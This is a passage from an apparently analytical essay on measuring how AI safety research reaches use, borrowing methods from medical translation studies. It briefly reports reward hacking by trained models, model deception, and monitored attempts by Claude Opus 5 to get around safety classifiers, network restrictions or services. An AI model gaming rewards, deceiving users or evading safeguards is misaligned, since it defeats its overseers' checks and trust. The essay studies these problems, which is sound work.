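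A random sample of 200 papers from a published list, such as the AI Safety Research Tracker's, would be enough to estimate the share that test a frontier model to within about seven percentage points, but not to compare small topics. The Tracker's database has only nine papers on control, so an auditor studying that topic should read all nine.

### How fast the sample ages

Arnett's audit stayed relevant for a decade because people and populations change slowly. Thalmayer and colleagues could use almost the same baseline again because the American and Western shares of the world's population had hardly changed. An audit of AI models lacks this stability because the set of models changes faster.

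For example, suppose researchers start testing a model when it is four months old, spend three months on the experiments and the writing, and wait another five for publication. The model is then a year old when the paper appears. If its developer releases a successor every four months, the paper describes a model that is three generations behind, and other researchers may cite the paper for years afterward. Yong and colleagues' 2025 survey still reuses results from early chat models.

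A repeated audit should compare how old the models were when the papers were published, and how many successors they had by then, rather than the names of the models. If half the papers in one audit used GPT-4 and none in the next did, researchers might be keeping up with new models or might have moved to another outdated one.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. If researchers show that a model can deceive its users, that remains true of the model and is still a reason to check later ones. A figure for how often models refuse dangerous requests becomes outdated much sooner. In the research on languages, *All Languages Matter* found a consistent gap in 2023. By 2026, Onuoha and colleagues described single-message attacks as largely under control, while attacks spread over several messages still worked. Someone who relied on the older, single-message tests might conclude that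 the problem was nearly solved.

Researchers can test how long a finding lasts, much as Many Labs 2 tested whether findings held in different places. They could choose 30 published safety results in advance and try to reproduce each on 20 models that differ in size, age and developer. If a result hardly varied, there would be less reason to worry that the original study had used a small or old model. If it grew or shrank steadily as models became more capable, the trend would be more useful than any single measurement.

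Sampling many models is in one way easier than sampling many people, as psychologists do, because a single team can run 20 models without recruiting anybody in 36 countries. But the models are not independent samples, since developers train on much of the same text and some models learn from the answers of others. If the 20 fell into five closely related families, testing them might provide little more evidence than testing five models. Companies can also withdraw older models, so a panel that has to last would need to include models whose weights anyone can keep.

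## How much of the research reaches use?

A field could choose important topics and study suitable samples, yet produce little that anyone uses. The translation rate measures how much of the research reaches use, but it can vary greatly depending on which findings are counted, which stage of use they must reach and how long they are given to reach it.

### Following a cohort

The standard way to measure a translation rate is to follow a cohort of findings. Researchers select findings from a fixed period, using a rule that ignores what happened to them later. They define the stages between discovery and use, search the same records for every finding, and report the share that reached each stage and how long it took.

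The alternative is to start from successes and work backwards. In the 1970s, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the research behind major clinical advances and judged that 40% of the essential articles had no clinical aim. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* reports that Grant and colleagues later called this study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid" and put the share of basic research at 2% to 21%. Even a repeatable version couldn't show how often basic research leads to an advance, because it would leave out the research that led to none.

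In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, studied work closer to the clinic. They took 367 therapies for 54 diseases from 122 systematic reviews of whether treatments tested in animals had carried over to people. For each therapy, they dated the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised trial. They also checked whether US regulators had approved the therapy or British or Swiss guidelines recommended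 it.

| Stage reached | 101 promising basic findings | All 367 animal-tested therapies | The 281 therapies with at least ten years' follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human study | not listed | 165 (45%) | 50% |
| Randomised trial | 27 (27%) | 132 (36%) | 40% |
| Randomised trial with a positive result | 19 (19%) | not listed | not listed |
| Licence or approval | 5 (5%) | 14 (4%) | 5% |
| Extensive use | 1 (1%) | not listed | not listed |

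Both studies found a rate of about 5%, but the match is largely a coincidence. The 2003 cohort had only five licensed findings, so the true rate for research like it could be from about 2% to 11%. The rate for animal-tested therapies depends on the mix of diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and only about 1% of those won approval, compared with about 10% of the other 115.

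Later authors have also changed the denominator. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 article on how researchers responded to the result, describes it as the share of interventions successful in animals that then win approval. Ineichen and colleagues counted therapies tested in animals, whether or not they worked. The approval rate among those that worked would presumably be higher.

The definition of success can matter even more. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injury tested in small rodents, classified 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials. Three won approval as new drugs for the injury studied, four had approval with caveats, and 29 had approval for something else. The success rate is 4% if only the first three count and 43% if all 36 do. The larger figure includes drugs such as statins, which doctors prescribe to lower cholesterol, so their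 approval is weak evidence that the research on injured rodents succeeded.

### Findings that need more time

A therapy first tested in animals last year is very unlikely to have won approval yet. Statisticians call such a case right-censored because observation ends before approval, which may still come. Counting every censored case as a failure underestimates the translation rate, especially in a field where most of the work is recent.

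One remedy is to count only the older findings. When Ineichen and colleagues left out therapies with less than ten years' follow-up, the share that had reached a human study rose only from 45% to 50%, because most of the therapies were already old. But this method discards all the evidence from recent cases.

Survival analysis keeps them. For example, suppose 50 findings are ten years old and 50 are two years old. In each group, five reached use within two years, and another 15 of the older findings have reached it since. A simple count gives 25 out of 100, or 25%. The Kaplan-Meier method instead calculates the share still waiting at time t:

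S(t) = Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of findings that reach use at step i, and nᵢ is the number still unused and under observation just before it. In the first two years, ten of the 100 findings reach use, so 90% are still unused. The 45 recent findings that are still unused then drop out of the calculation, because they have been observed for only two years. Of the 45 older findings that remain, 15 reach use. The share still unused after ten years is 0.9 × 30/45, or 60%, so the estimated translation rate is 40%.

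This estimate assumes that companies will adopt recent findings at the same rate as they adopted older ones. If they have become quicker to adopt research, or more reluctant, it will be wrong.

Estimates of the time to translation have a similar problem. Ineichen and colleagues report median times of five years to a human study, seven to a randomised trial and ten to approval, but each median includes only the therapies that reached that stage. They couldn't estimate a median for all the therapies, because fewer than half had reached even a human study by the end of follow-up. The slowest approval took 34 years, and other slow therapies may still be approved.

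The 2003 cohort suggests that an auditor should wait 10 to 12 years before concluding that a finding won't lead to a human study, because findings that hadn't led to one by then seldom did later. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes a study that followed 51 applications to run animal experiments and found very little clinical use, but the review warns that the study's ten-year window may have been too short.

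### Predicting use from citations

Funders would like to know sooner whether research reaches use. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) looked at an earlier stage that is easier to count, when a clinical trial or guideline cites the paper. About a quarter of the papers from 1995 had such a citation within 20 years. The share was 30% for papers only about humans and 14% for papers with no human subject matter.

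Hutchins and colleagues trained a model to predict which papers would get a clinical citation. It used 22 features, including how often a paper was cited and whether the papers citing it were about people, animals or molecules. With only two years of data after publication, 84% of the predictions were correct, which they compare with 19% by chance.

That comparison makes the result look better than it is. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the 19% is presumably the share of papers that get a clinical citation. If so, predicting "no" for every paper would be right 81% of the time.

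The F1 score is more informative, because it ignores the papers that the model correctly dismisses. It combines precision (P), the share of flagged papers that do get a clinical citation, with recall (R), the share of the cited papers that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here it was 0.56. If 19% of papers get a clinical citation, the two results imply that the model would flag about 174 of every 1,000 papers, about 102 of them correctly, and miss about 88 that do get a clinical citation. The model is therefore useful for sorting a large portfolio but not for judging a single paper.

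The model was also right more often than experts. Using the citations available by late 2014, it was right on 81% of the papers the experts had rated, while they were right on 69%. But the experts had answered a different question, which was whether the results could improve health.

*Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, a later study of 43.3 million papers, used titles, abstracts and publication details to predict which papers would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Its models scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The study reports that a paper's text is more useful than its citations for making these predictions.

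A clinical citation still doesn't show that research reached use, because a trial can cite a paper in passing, and the treatment it tests can fail. Hutchins and colleagues found that trials that had a positive result or moved on to the next phase were only slightly more likely to cite papers with high scores.

Citation-based predictions are also a poor tool for correcting attention bias because they depend partly on early attention. A funder who backed only high-scoring papers would send more money to topics that were already popular. The scores also favour work on people. *The positive impact on translational research of Fondazione italiana di ricerca* reports that when an Italian foundation for research on motor neurone disease applied the method to 248 papers it had funded, most fell near the molecular and cellular end of the scale. About 65% of the foundation's projects were basic research,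 so the result reflected its funding choices and didn't show whether they were bad.

### What a low rate can mean

A low rate can have several causes, most of which don't involve studying the wrong topics. Some researchers who cite Ineichen and colleagues nonetheless take the 5% rate as confirmation that animal research is exhausted.

As a simple model, a finding reaches use only if it holds up outside the original study (with probability v), if someone can turn it into something practical (s), and if someone chooses to pay for that (c). The translation rate is then:

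r = v × s × c

The rate is 5% if any one of v, s and c is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, so we can't tell from the rate alone which one is low. The remedy would be better studies if it is v, more patience if it is s, and public money if it is c.

Medicine has evidence for all three. Ineichen and colleagues think weak studies are the most likely reason that so few therapies are approved. Researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In experiments on cardiac arrest, animals got the drug after an average of about 9.5 minutes, compared with about 19.4 minutes for people.

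The problems may also have been harder than anyone realised. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, suggests that the basic science of the 1980s and 1990s was too simple to deliver what it promised. It focused on one or a few biological pathways at a time, while common diseases can involve hundreds of genes.

Commercial decisions also matter. In the 2003 cohort, findings with an industry author moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as others (95% range, 3 to 19). Ioannidis thinks this suggests that companies mostly develop research they were part of from the start. It could also mean that companies are good at spotting promising work early and joining it.

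Even the choice of what to develop may depend little on the evidence. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had protected the animals' brains about as well as those that didn't. If selection depends so little on the evidence, making animal research more relevant wouldn't help much without also changing how treatments are selected.

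A low rate can also be acceptable. If the one finding in 101 that came into wide use saved enough lives, the whole cohort may have been worth its cost. And the rate is an average over past work, so it doesn't measure the return on the next grant.

Comparing topics is more informative if they are similar in other respects. In Ineichen and colleagues' data, three of 15 cancer therapies (20%) won approval, compared with about 1% of those for circulatory diseases. The cancer sample is small, but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap still doesn't show that circulatory diseases get too much research, because they do far more harm than most diseases, and trials may be harder to run in the minutes after a cardiac arrest than in a cancer clinic.

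Suppose instead that two topics matter equally, have findings of the same age and kind, and offer companies the same commercial prospects. If 20% of the findings on one reach use and only 2% on the other, then probably either the second topic is less tractable or its researchers are choosing questions whose answers nobody can use. Either would be a reason to move some effort. Such comparisons could eventually test the tractability ratings experts have given AI safety topics.

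### Four stages for alignment research

Alignment research has no regulator that licenses techniques, but four stages could play a similar part.

| Stage | What counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A paper, preprint or report describes a technique or finding that others could test | Some companies never publish what they learn |
| Reproduced | Someone gets the main result again on a model that is at the frontier at the time | Few people are paid to repeat experiments |
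| Adopted | A developer's own documents state that it uses the technique on a named model | Documents are incomplete, and "use" can mean a single trial |
| Effective | A comparison shows that the technique reduces a specific failure in deployment | Only the developer has the data |

An auditor should record the date of each stage separately instead of assuming the stages happen in order. In medicine, 49 therapies had their first published animal study after their first human trial. A company can likewise use a technique for a year before publishing it.

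Reproduction needs a definition of "frontier" that changes over time, because academic papers lag well behind new models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) looked at the most capable model in each of thousands of papers that evaluate AI. That model was GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025. In papers from early 2026, it was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Most of these papers are about medicine or other applications, so alignment researchers may use newer models.

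Repeating an experiment can also support one technique while counting against a similar one. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, and models that learn it can start to misbehave in other ways. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent that wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained with such prompts misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack. Training on invented documents made a model believe that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but it didn't provide the same protection. An auditor who treated the two methods as one finding would have to record the result as both a success and a failure.

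Right-censoring is severe in this field because most papers are too recent to show whether they will be used. About 91% of the papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker date from 2024 or later. The roughly 210 older papers average about 12 for each of the 17 topics, and the newer topics would have very few. An auditor could add preprints and reports, but would still have to wait several years before comparing most topics.

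### From human preferences to products

Learning from human feedback is the clearest case of alignment research that reached use. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

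P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and if A scores one point more, it is about 73%. The system then practised the task, using the reward model's scores in place of a person's judgement. This let people teach it goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip.

Researchers later replaced the clips with pieces of text. In January 2022, about four and a half years after the paper, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained partly in this way, the default for its paying developers. It released ChatGPT that November. The forum post *Current AI safety techniques?* quotes OpenAI as calling the method in 2022 "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still mentions workers who help improve its models through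 "preference selection".

The method clearly passed the first three stages, but the fourth is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that paid raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's on prompts that customers had submitted. This test was close to deployment conditions, but it measured raters' preferences, not whether users came to less harm.

Companies also had a strong commercial reason to adopt it, since people will pay more for a model that follows instructions. They might have been much slower to adopt a technique that made models equally safe but less useful, so adoption alone is a poor measure of safety benefit. An auditor could ask people to rate each technique's commercial value without knowing which ones companies adopted, then compare topics with similar ratings.

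Tracing one success backwards shows that an alignment paper can change a product, but not how many other papers from 2017 did. Comroe and Dripps's study has the same weakness.

### Interpretability in a system card

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with three interpretability techniques while assessing the model's alignment. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Attribution graphs trace how such features lead to an answer. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

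Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models in 2023, so they took two to three years to reach this card. Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts, and some of that research has evidently reached a developer's safety testing. Anthropic also lists white-box analyses, which look inside the model, among the checks on its alignment assessment of Opus 5.

But "experimented with" is a weak form of adoption. The company could have experimented with the techniques without relying on them or being willing to delay a release because of what they showed. The techniques are ways to investigate a model, so they could reduce failures only if someone acted on the results. An auditor should therefore distinguish between trials, routine use, and decisions that depended on the technique.

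The same auditor should save a dated copy of each card, since Anthropic has edited the one for Opus 4.6 after publication.

### Nobody seems to have counted

No one appears to have published a count of how many alignment findings turn up in system cards. The closest is *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. Academics had made most of the datasets. The review found that the publications accompanying new models used only a small fraction of those available, and that developers' choices were highly idiosyncratic. But a developer needs only a few good tests, so most datasets could go unused even if every one were useful.

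Counting the published techniques that reach use looks feasible. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) presents what Liu found by reading 13 of Anthropic's model cards, from Claude 2 to Mythos Preview, and extracting everything about reward hacking, including how the company tried to prevent it. Someone could search the cards in the same way for a list of published techniques. It would be better to draw up the list first, because starting with techniques in the cards and tracing their origins would find only the successes.

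The results would depend heavily on how much each developer writes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety terms in the cards of open-weight models and found that the number depended more on who made the model than on its popularity or technical features. Cards from Meta and Google used such terms more often than cards from Qwen. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't explain how anyone had tested for it. Comparing topics within one company's documents would therefore be safer than comparing companies.

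### What companies keep to themselves

If a card doesn't mention a technique, the company may have rejected it, never heard of it, or used it without saying so. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about a safeguard that attackers could study or a training method that competitors could copy.

Suppose an auditor follows 200 findings. In their documents, developers confirm that they use 20 and say that they tried and dropped ten, but they don't mention the other 170. The adoption rate could be anything from 10% to 95%. Reporting it as 10% would assume that developers use none of the 170. The range would narrow if developers answered a confidential questionnaire about those findings, or if an outside auditor could inspect their training and deployment records.

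Secrecy could also distort comparisons between topics. A company has little reason to hide that it uses a public benchmark, but may not want to describe how its monitoring works. Monitoring research would then look less useful than benchmark research even if the company relied on both equally.

The last stage depends on deployment data, which are scarce in published safety research. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep most of these data private and may face legal liability if they disclose them. They suggest giving researchers structured access to the data, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

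Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. The low rate doesn't show which technique, if any, was responsible. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare otherwise similar models or periods with and without a given technique.

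Measuring whether a technique reduces rare failures also requires a great deal of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a technique had cut a failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a company would need about 470,000 completions with the technique and as many without. A large developer could easily collect that many, but an academic group could not. The required number would be higher if many of the failures came from the same few users or tasks.

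### Research for systems that do not exist yet

Some alignment research is about AI systems more capable than any that exist. A method for supervising such a system can't reduce its failures before anyone has deployed it, so a low translation rate today is almost no evidence about the method's value. Survival analysis can partly solve this problem if the auditor measures each finding's time to use from when a suitable system first becomes available, not from when the paper comes out. Until such a system is available, the auditor should list the finding separately instead of counting it as a failure.

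Researchers could use this exemption as an excuse by always claiming that the right system was still to come. They should state at publication what a system must be able to do before anyone could test the idea. If such a system appears and nobody runs the test, that counts as a failure of translation.

Reproduction on a frontier model is also a poor test for work that never used a model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored safety papers by how much they depended on AI capabilities. None of the theory and agent foundations papers it scored needed a frontier model. Checking the proof would be a better second stage for a theorem.

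An auditor can also measure indirect influence with a method from medicine. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* defines a paper's translational distance as the fewest citation steps between it and research on humans. For alignment, the end point could be a developer's system card. If a card cites an experiment that cites a theory paper, the theory paper has a distance of two. This would give theorists credit for ideas that other people made practical. But the auditor would have to read the papers in the chain, because a passing mention in an introduction also counts as a step.
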